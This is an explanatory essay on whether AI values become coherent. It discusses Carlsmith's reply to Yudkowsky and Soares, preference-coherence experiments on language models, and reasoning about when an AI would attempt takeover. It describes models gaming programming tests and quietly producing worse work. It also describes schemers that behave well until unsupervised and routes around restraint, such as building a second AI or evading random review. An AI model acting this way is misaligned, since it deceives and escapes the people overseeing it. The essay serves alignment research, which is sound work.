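The honesty rule and the score-seeking rule differ only where honesty doesn't score best, and in those cases training rewards score-seeking. Developers can repair the programming tests so that gaming them never raises the score. Both rules would then fit all the rewards, and which one the network learns would depend on other things, such as which is easier for it to represent. Developers can also check for score-seeking in ways that don't affect the reward.

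This calculation assumes that training merges the values. If the model instead merges them by reflecting on them, the values active at the time matter most, which is why Turner thinks reflection can protect them. An honest model would see that "do whatever scores best" would lead it to lie, which would give it a reason to reject that rule. Its habit of gaming tests might not affect the decision, because that habit is active only around tests. But if the model reflects as part of a graded task, the habit could well be active, and training would reinforce whichever conclusion scored best.

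The model might also decide that a test is a puzzle rather than a question, and that honesty therefore doesn't apply. It would then have an explanation for its two habits and keep both.

Optimists hope that the most widely reinforced values will prevail as AI becomes more capable, which would favour honesty and kindness. A tendency towards simpler values need not count against good ones either. Ngo thinks that even a superintelligence would use concepts at many scales, as people do, so "maximise human flourishing" might be nearly as simple for it as "maximise power". Pessimists reply that power and high scores are useful in almost every task, including those where honesty is a disadvantage.

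A value's breadth should matter most when a model reflects on its values, while training should select motives mainly for their usefulness. The optimists' case is therefore weaker for a model trained mostly on long, automatically scored tasks, unless developers can make the scoring very hard to fool.

### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

The best-known evidence that values become more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. A single utility score for each outcome also predicted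 larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

However, a consistent ranking of a fixed list may not extend to new cases. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested models on 100 of these outcomes, with seven versions of each, running from worst to best. The models compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. As an outcome improves, a model with coherent values should never become less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

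Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4, both with and without written reasoning. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, but the results for other models were weaker.

| Model | Sequences that never fall, without reasoning | Sequences that never fall, with reasoning | Sequences with a clear trend, without reasoning | Sequences with a clear trend, with reasoning |
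|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The last two columns suggest a problem with the measure. A flat sequence never falls, so a model that rejects all seven versions gets a perfect consistency score. With reasoning, clear trends became rarer in all six models, and Opus 4.6 had the highest consistency score and the fewest clear trends. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from models more often choosing the same outcome in all seven versions. That pattern is compatible with coherent values but is weak evidence for them.

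Ajayi and colleagues also report that reasoning helped least on religion and personal freedom, where the models were least consistent to begin with. They conclude that reasoning brings out existing structure rather than creating it. If so, reasoning does not yet resolve the conflicts that matter most to Ngo's argument. But this finding is based on one set of statements about religion and three about personal freedom.

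The models in these experiments chose between descriptions, and their choices had no consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of -0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured whichever option came first or second weakened the correlation only slightly, to -0.60. For professional tasks, the correlation after the same exclusion was -0.25 among 13 models, which could easily be chance.

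By contrast, the earlier paper *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) found that preferences became less stable as models became larger and more capable. Together, the experiments suggest that more capable models often rank familiar options more consistently, but this consistency doesn't always extend to variations on those options.

### From consistent choices to behaviour

Even a very consistent ranking of outcomes may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted such rankings for seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome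 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to try hard improved their work in 76.8% of comparisons, so they were capable of doing better.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between the values models state and the advice they give. Having models reason in four steps before replying did not reliably close this gap. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning could shift some of the values a model expresses without further training.

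Aversion to harmful causes did affect the writing. When winning would fund such a cause, judges preferred the models' work to work done with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. This is encouraging for optimists, because a trained aversion affected behaviour when the models' own rankings did not. But doing a job badly without saying so is a poor form of restraint, and developers would not want it to spread.

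None of these experiments observes a model reflecting on conflicting values and then tests which of those values the model still acts on. *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, a proposal by the researcher Tim Hua, argues that current models are good enough for researchers to start measuring this, although Hua doesn't think drifting values are a real problem in them yet.

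Comparisons between models give only a rough idea of which values would prevail as models become more coherent. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, as developers would hope. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had changed, which is closer to a convergent drive. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show the models actively resist such changes.

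In the task experiment, all 20 models tended to avoid questions where the honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimate that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one with no uncomfortable answer only about 14% of the time. A model with this preference could make its values consistent by deciding that honesty forbids false statements but doesn't require it to volunteer bad news.

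## Carlsmith's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on how reliable restraint must be

An AI's values may not have to merge before they become dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with a tangle of separate drives, yet still conclude that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, would destroy humanity. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith replies that an AI with strange motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and spoke only for himself.

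### A tangle of strange drives

Yudkowsky and Soares use an example in the book's online supplement to explain why an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. They imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks from the owner. Most likely it has many such preferences, which together happen to produce a red barn. A much smarter AI with the same preferences might satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with barns.

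Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of friendly chatbots. Many forces inside the model push in different directions, and friendliness is where they currently balance. That balance could shift when the model's intelligence or inputs change. They cite evolution as a precedent. It "trained" people to reproduce, but hardly anyone rushed to use sperm and egg banks when these gave people the chance to have hundreds of offspring.

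According to the book, such an AI would want power because at least one of its many preferences is likely to be open-ended, so that a little more matter or energy would always satisfy it better. For example, if an AI has 100 drives, each with a 3% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one is open-ended is about 95%.

This is how Yudkowsky and Soares get from patchy values to a general drive for power without assuming a master goal. But the calculation includes all the drives an AI has, and on the deflationary picture most are inactive at any given time. An open-ended drive can direct a long project only if it is active when the AI makes its plans.

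### The same values with new options

Yudkowsky's older term for this kind of failure is "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well during development but causes harm once it becomes more capable. In a deliberately simple example, an AI has the goal of producing smiles. While it is weak, the best way to do that is to make people happy. Once it can build things out of molecules, it covers the world in tiny smiley faces. In another version, the AI is a schemer that behaves well until its developers can no longer stop it.

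The AI's values stay the same through both disasters, but its good behaviour disappears because it was only a means to something else. A context disaster therefore doesn't require context-bound values. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin even though its aim carried over perfectly.

Yudkowsky compares testing a weak AI to drawing from a barrel. The draws can give a statistical guarantee about what else is in that barrel, but not about a different barrel. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, also from the online supplement, he and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations unlike its training, because it would have options nobody has had before. They add that the best solution to a problem tends to be extreme. For instance, an AI that designs a factory purely for output will accept any amount of noise for a slight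 gain in output.

### Rejecting harmful options

Carlsmith isn't sure that AI motives will be so strange. Language models learn early in training what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so training can build motives out of those concepts. Evolution couldn't do the same with genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it. But he still finds strange motives plausible, and he accepts that an AI with enormous power and slightly wrong long-term goals would probably create a world with almost nothing of value in it.

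Carlsmith thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions without going rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or seizing control. Such an AI needs restraint on "dangerous inputs", which he defines in *Giving AIs safe motivations* as contexts in which the AI could successfully go rogue. Strange motives imply that an AI will behave oddly somewhere, but disaster follows only if it behaves oddly on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, and only if the odd behaviour is something like a grab for power.

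Better goals would not remove the need for restraint. Carlsmith points out that even an AI with perfect long-term values would probably take control if it easily could, because people make mistakes and fight one another, and leaving them in charge would probably lead to a worse future by the AI's own standards. Under the standard argument for AI takeover, this holds even if the AI also obeys every moral rule people endorse, since it would look for a way to take control that breaks none of them.

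An aligned value that carries over to every situation can therefore still produce a convergent drive, if the value concerns how the distant future goes. Optimists want an AI's good values to be general and its drives for power to be context-bound, but if its good values concern the distant future, its drives for power may be general too.

Carlsmith answers by basing restraint on the properties of an act, much as in the earlier example of an AI that refused to lie even when one lie would have prevented a hundred later ones. An instruction-following AI would check whether an action follows its instructions. If instructed to make money over ten years, it would plan for ten years only because of that instruction, and it would stop if instructed to stop.

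Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will act on consistent preferences, because inconsistent ones lead to choices that leave the agents worse off. An AI that refuses to tell the one lie can look inconsistent by this standard. Carlsmith replies that its preferences can be consistent at each moment but differ from one moment to the next. Even if this leaves the AI worse off, the loss may be too small for training to remove the trait.

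### Four factors in the decision to go rogue

Carlsmith sorts the motives behind such a decision into four factors:

- **Ambition** is how much the AI wants the power it would gain by going rogue.
- **Satisfaction** is how happy it is with the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.
- **Inhibition** is how averse it is to the ways of going rogue, such as deceiving people.
- **Failure aversion** is how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt.

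Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, its ordinary work at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. The only route to a takeover involves deception, which the AI dislikes enough to subtract 20 from the value of any attempt. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth 100p − 20, which is more than the value of ordinary work only if p is above 80%.

| Change to the example | Chance of success above which the AI makes an attempt |
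|---|---|
| No change | 80% |
| More ambition: success is worth 200 | 40% |
| More satisfaction: ordinary work is worth 85 | It never makes one |
| No inhibition: a route opens that involves no deception | 60% |
| More failure aversion: a failed attempt is worth −100 | 90% |

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume that attempting a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. In the example, that means success is nearly certain and there are so many routes that some of them trigger no inhibition. An attempt is then worth almost 100, so even an AI that values its ordinary work at 95 and has only a little ambition will make one. Carlsmith doubts that these conditions will hold for AIs of intermediate capability, especially if developers restrict what the AIs can do.

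Developers can't simply remove all ambition from AIs, because customers will want some AIs to pursue results over several years. But a few years is much less than the whole future, and an AI that checks other AIs for suspicious behaviour may need no long-term goals.

Each of the four factors can also depend on context. Suppose an attempt has a 70% chance of success, and the AI in the example has its full inhibition when it gives advice but none when it acts as an agent. It will hold back as an adviser and make the attempt as an agent, although its ambition is the same in both roles.

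### Cats and honesty

Carlsmith's main comparison is with image classifiers. People can fool these programs with altered pictures that would never fool a human, so the programs evidently don't recognise cats the way we do. But they are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those they trained on. Carlsmith compares choosing a picture with a cat in it to choosing an option that fits someone's instructions. If the training data are accurate and the AI isn't scheming, he sees no clear reason why AIs should generalise much worse on the second task than on the first.

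He also imagines two AIs that are equally honest in training. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that gives the same verdicts in every training case. The second AI is dangerous only if the difference affects what it does in a dangerous situation. If schmonesty allows lying to computer programs but not to people, and a program monitors the AI's work, the difference could be disastrous. It would hardly matter if schmonesty differed from honesty only about white lies in birthday cards.

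Carlsmith suspects that restraint tolerates such errors better than long-term goals do. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph requires a less exact concept than producing the most catlike image possible, because the second task pushes the concept to its extremes. Restraint is more like recognition, since an honest person rules out dishonest acts and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest act available.

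This is a good reason to doubt that every flaw in an AI's values is fatal, but it doesn't show how many flaws restraint can survive. Carlsmith acknowledges that an AI that could destroy the world must be far more reliable than one that sorts photographs. An AI searching for ways to reach a goal may also keep coming up with plans that test its own restraint, a problem that a program sorting photographs doesn't face.

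### Does good behaviour count as evidence?

Carlsmith accuses people who worry about alignment of using evidence selectively. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved badly toward users in 2023, many took it as a sign that alignment is hard, but they didn't take the scarcity of similar incidents as a sign that it is easy. He thinks people also learn from bad behaviour in new situations but not from good behaviour.

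Carlsmith is right that both incidents and their absence must count as evidence, but they needn't count equally. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and puts the chance of a serious incident in a given year at 20% if it is hard and 5% if it is easy. An incident should raise their estimate that alignment is hard from 50% to 80%. A year without one should lower it only to 46%, and four such years in a row to about 33%.

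One reader answered that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't expected to see bad cases so early and were already pessimistic before any appeared. On their view, an AI that wants reward will behave well while it can't escape control, so its good behaviour in new but supervised situations is weak evidence of what it will do later. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a con man who hopes to steal billions. The con man will hand over five-dollar bills beforehand, as an honest person would, so handing them over isn't evidence that he is honest.

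This answer is consistent, but it applies mainly to AIs that are capable of pretending. If a model can't plan a deception, its good behaviour is evidence of how its training generalised. Carlsmith noted in 2025 that the power-seeking seen so far mostly served goals people could recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. No AI had yet gone rogue in an especially worrying way in pursuit of an alien long-term goal, he wrote, though this could change fast.

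### The first critical attempt

Carlsmith concedes that good behaviour has to carry over from safe inputs to dangerous ones the first time it matters, and that strange motives make this harder to predict. Power might tempt an AI that had never had any. A wider choice of actions might reveal that its restraint was shallow, and greater intelligence might change how it understands its own rules. If the AI is also faking good behaviour, the evidence from safe inputs is misleading, so developers have to rule out faking before they can trust their tests.

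Pessimists think no amount of gradual progress removes this step. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter describes the step as the gap between failures that people can learn from and a failure that "kills the observer".

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom a reader quotes in response to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, objects that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The first claim may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. It is more useful to ask how different the critical situation will be from the ones people have studied. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that dividing situations into familiar and unfamiliar is too crude, because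 it matters how far a situation is from training and in what ways.

Carlsmith suggests two ways to shorten the distance. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test it thoroughly at its new level before giving it more freedom. They could also keep training it on a random sample of its real work. If they review one task in ten and the AI can't tell which, the unreviewed tasks look the same to it as the reviewed ones, although some might offer a real chance to do harm.

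These proposals would help most with an AI whose capabilities grow in manageable steps. They would help less if AIs improved themselves until they were far more intelligent and had far more options than in training, which *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* takes to be the book's core argument. Random review also works badly against irreversible harm, because nine in ten harmful acts would go unreviewed and the review of the tenth might come too late.

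In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky rejects the suggestion that he demands perfection and writes that he is asking only for a significant chance that anyone survives. *Resources for Chapter 10*, from his book with Soares, similarly defines the challenge as getting useful work from a superintelligent AI reliably and without a catastrophe, which is close to Carlsmith's own aim. But even a modest aim can require great precision, and the disagreement is about whether small errors in an AI's motives would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith says he has seen no good argument that restraint is as fragile as long-term goals.

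### Harmful routes that no inhibition covers

Carlsmith damages his case most by conceding a problem that researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. An AI trained to avoid certain ways of gaining power may find a similar way that its developers didn't think of. For example, an AI that will not lie might mislead people with true statements, or build a second AI that is willing to lie.

Suppose an AI's restraint leads it to reject 99.9% of the harmful plans it considers. If it considers ten, it will probably reject them all, but if it considers 10,000, about ten will get through, and one is enough to cause harm. Considering more plans therefore makes the same restraint less effective, even though the AI's values haven't changed. Restricting the AI's options reduces the number of harmful plans that would work, which is why Carlsmith relies on such restrictions as well as on the AI's motives.

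If an inhibition is too weak, the AI will override it when enough is at stake, but strengthening it causes other problems. For example, an AI that gives honesty absolute priority may become obsessed with the tiny chance that something it says is false, and get little else done. Carlsmith guesses that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea, although Anthropic uses a few for extreme cases.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay doubted that this kind of restraint would go very deep. People often follow rules because they want to think well of themselves, but developers mostly train AIs to achieve results, so an AI might treat its restraint as an obstacle to plan around. The commenter would rather give the AI the single goal of keeping certain people in control and have it follow instructions to serve that goal. This would remove the conflict between goal and rule, but safety would again depend on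 a goal about the future. Carlsmith calls relying on a long-term goal of keeping humans empowered "a dicey game".

### One harmful act or a long campaign

How reliable an AI's restraint has to be depends partly on whether a single act could do the damage. Giving a terrorist the missing step in making a weapon takes one decision, while taking over a country would require a long series of decisions.

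In an example of the first kind, an AI company's models meet 10,000 dangerous situations. Restraint fails in 1% of them, a harmful drive is active in 1%, and harm occurs only when both happen in the same situation. If the two are independent, the company should expect one harmful act, and there is a 63% chance of at least one. If a single cue both switches off restraint and activates the drive, the company should expect 100 harmful acts. Even if only a tenth of the restraint failures come from such a cue, it should expect about 11.

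A shared cue is quite plausible. In the fish-recipe experiment, a mention of the sea was enough to make an otherwise well-behaved model give harmful advice. Lack of supervision could have a similar effect if a model learned restraint only under supervision and can tell that it now has a chance to get something it wants.

Testing can't easily rule out failures this rare. To be 95% confident that harmful acts occur in fewer than one situation in 10,000, a company would need to run about 30,000 tests and see no harmful acts. The tests would also have to resemble the dangerous situations, which is hard to arrange without letting the model do real harm.

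Carlsmith hopes to use AIs about as reliable as today's chatbots for research on making later AIs safe. If a few copies go rogue on unusual inputs, he expects that people can call on the rest for help. This is reasonable if the failures are scattered and the damage can be repaired, but less reassuring if even one act is irreversible or the other copies receive the same inputs.

A drive that is active only some of the time seems much less likely to sustain a long campaign. A plan that needs the drive to be active at each of 20 independent steps succeeds 12% of the time if the chance at each step is 90%, and about one time in a million if it is 50%. The 20 steps also give restraint 20 chances to stop the plan, compared with one for a single harmful act.

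But the calculation treats every step as a new context, which may be wrong. An AI working on a long project reads its instructions and notes before each step. Anything in them that activates the drive at the start will probably still be there at the end, as the Python format would be throughout a programming job. The table shows what happens when several steps share a context and the drive is active for all of them or none.

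| How the 20 steps are grouped | Plan succeeds if the drive is active in 90% of contexts | Plan succeeds if the drive is active in 50% of contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 contexts of one step | 12% | About one in a million |
| 4 contexts of five steps | 66% | 6% |
| 1 context of 20 steps | 90% | 50% |

If the whole project counts as one context, the length of the plan offers no protection, and restraint has one opportunity instead of 20. A drive absent from most of a model's work could then last as long as a takeover requires. Which row applies depends on what the model treats as a change of context, so knowing that its values are context-bound isn't enough to tell.
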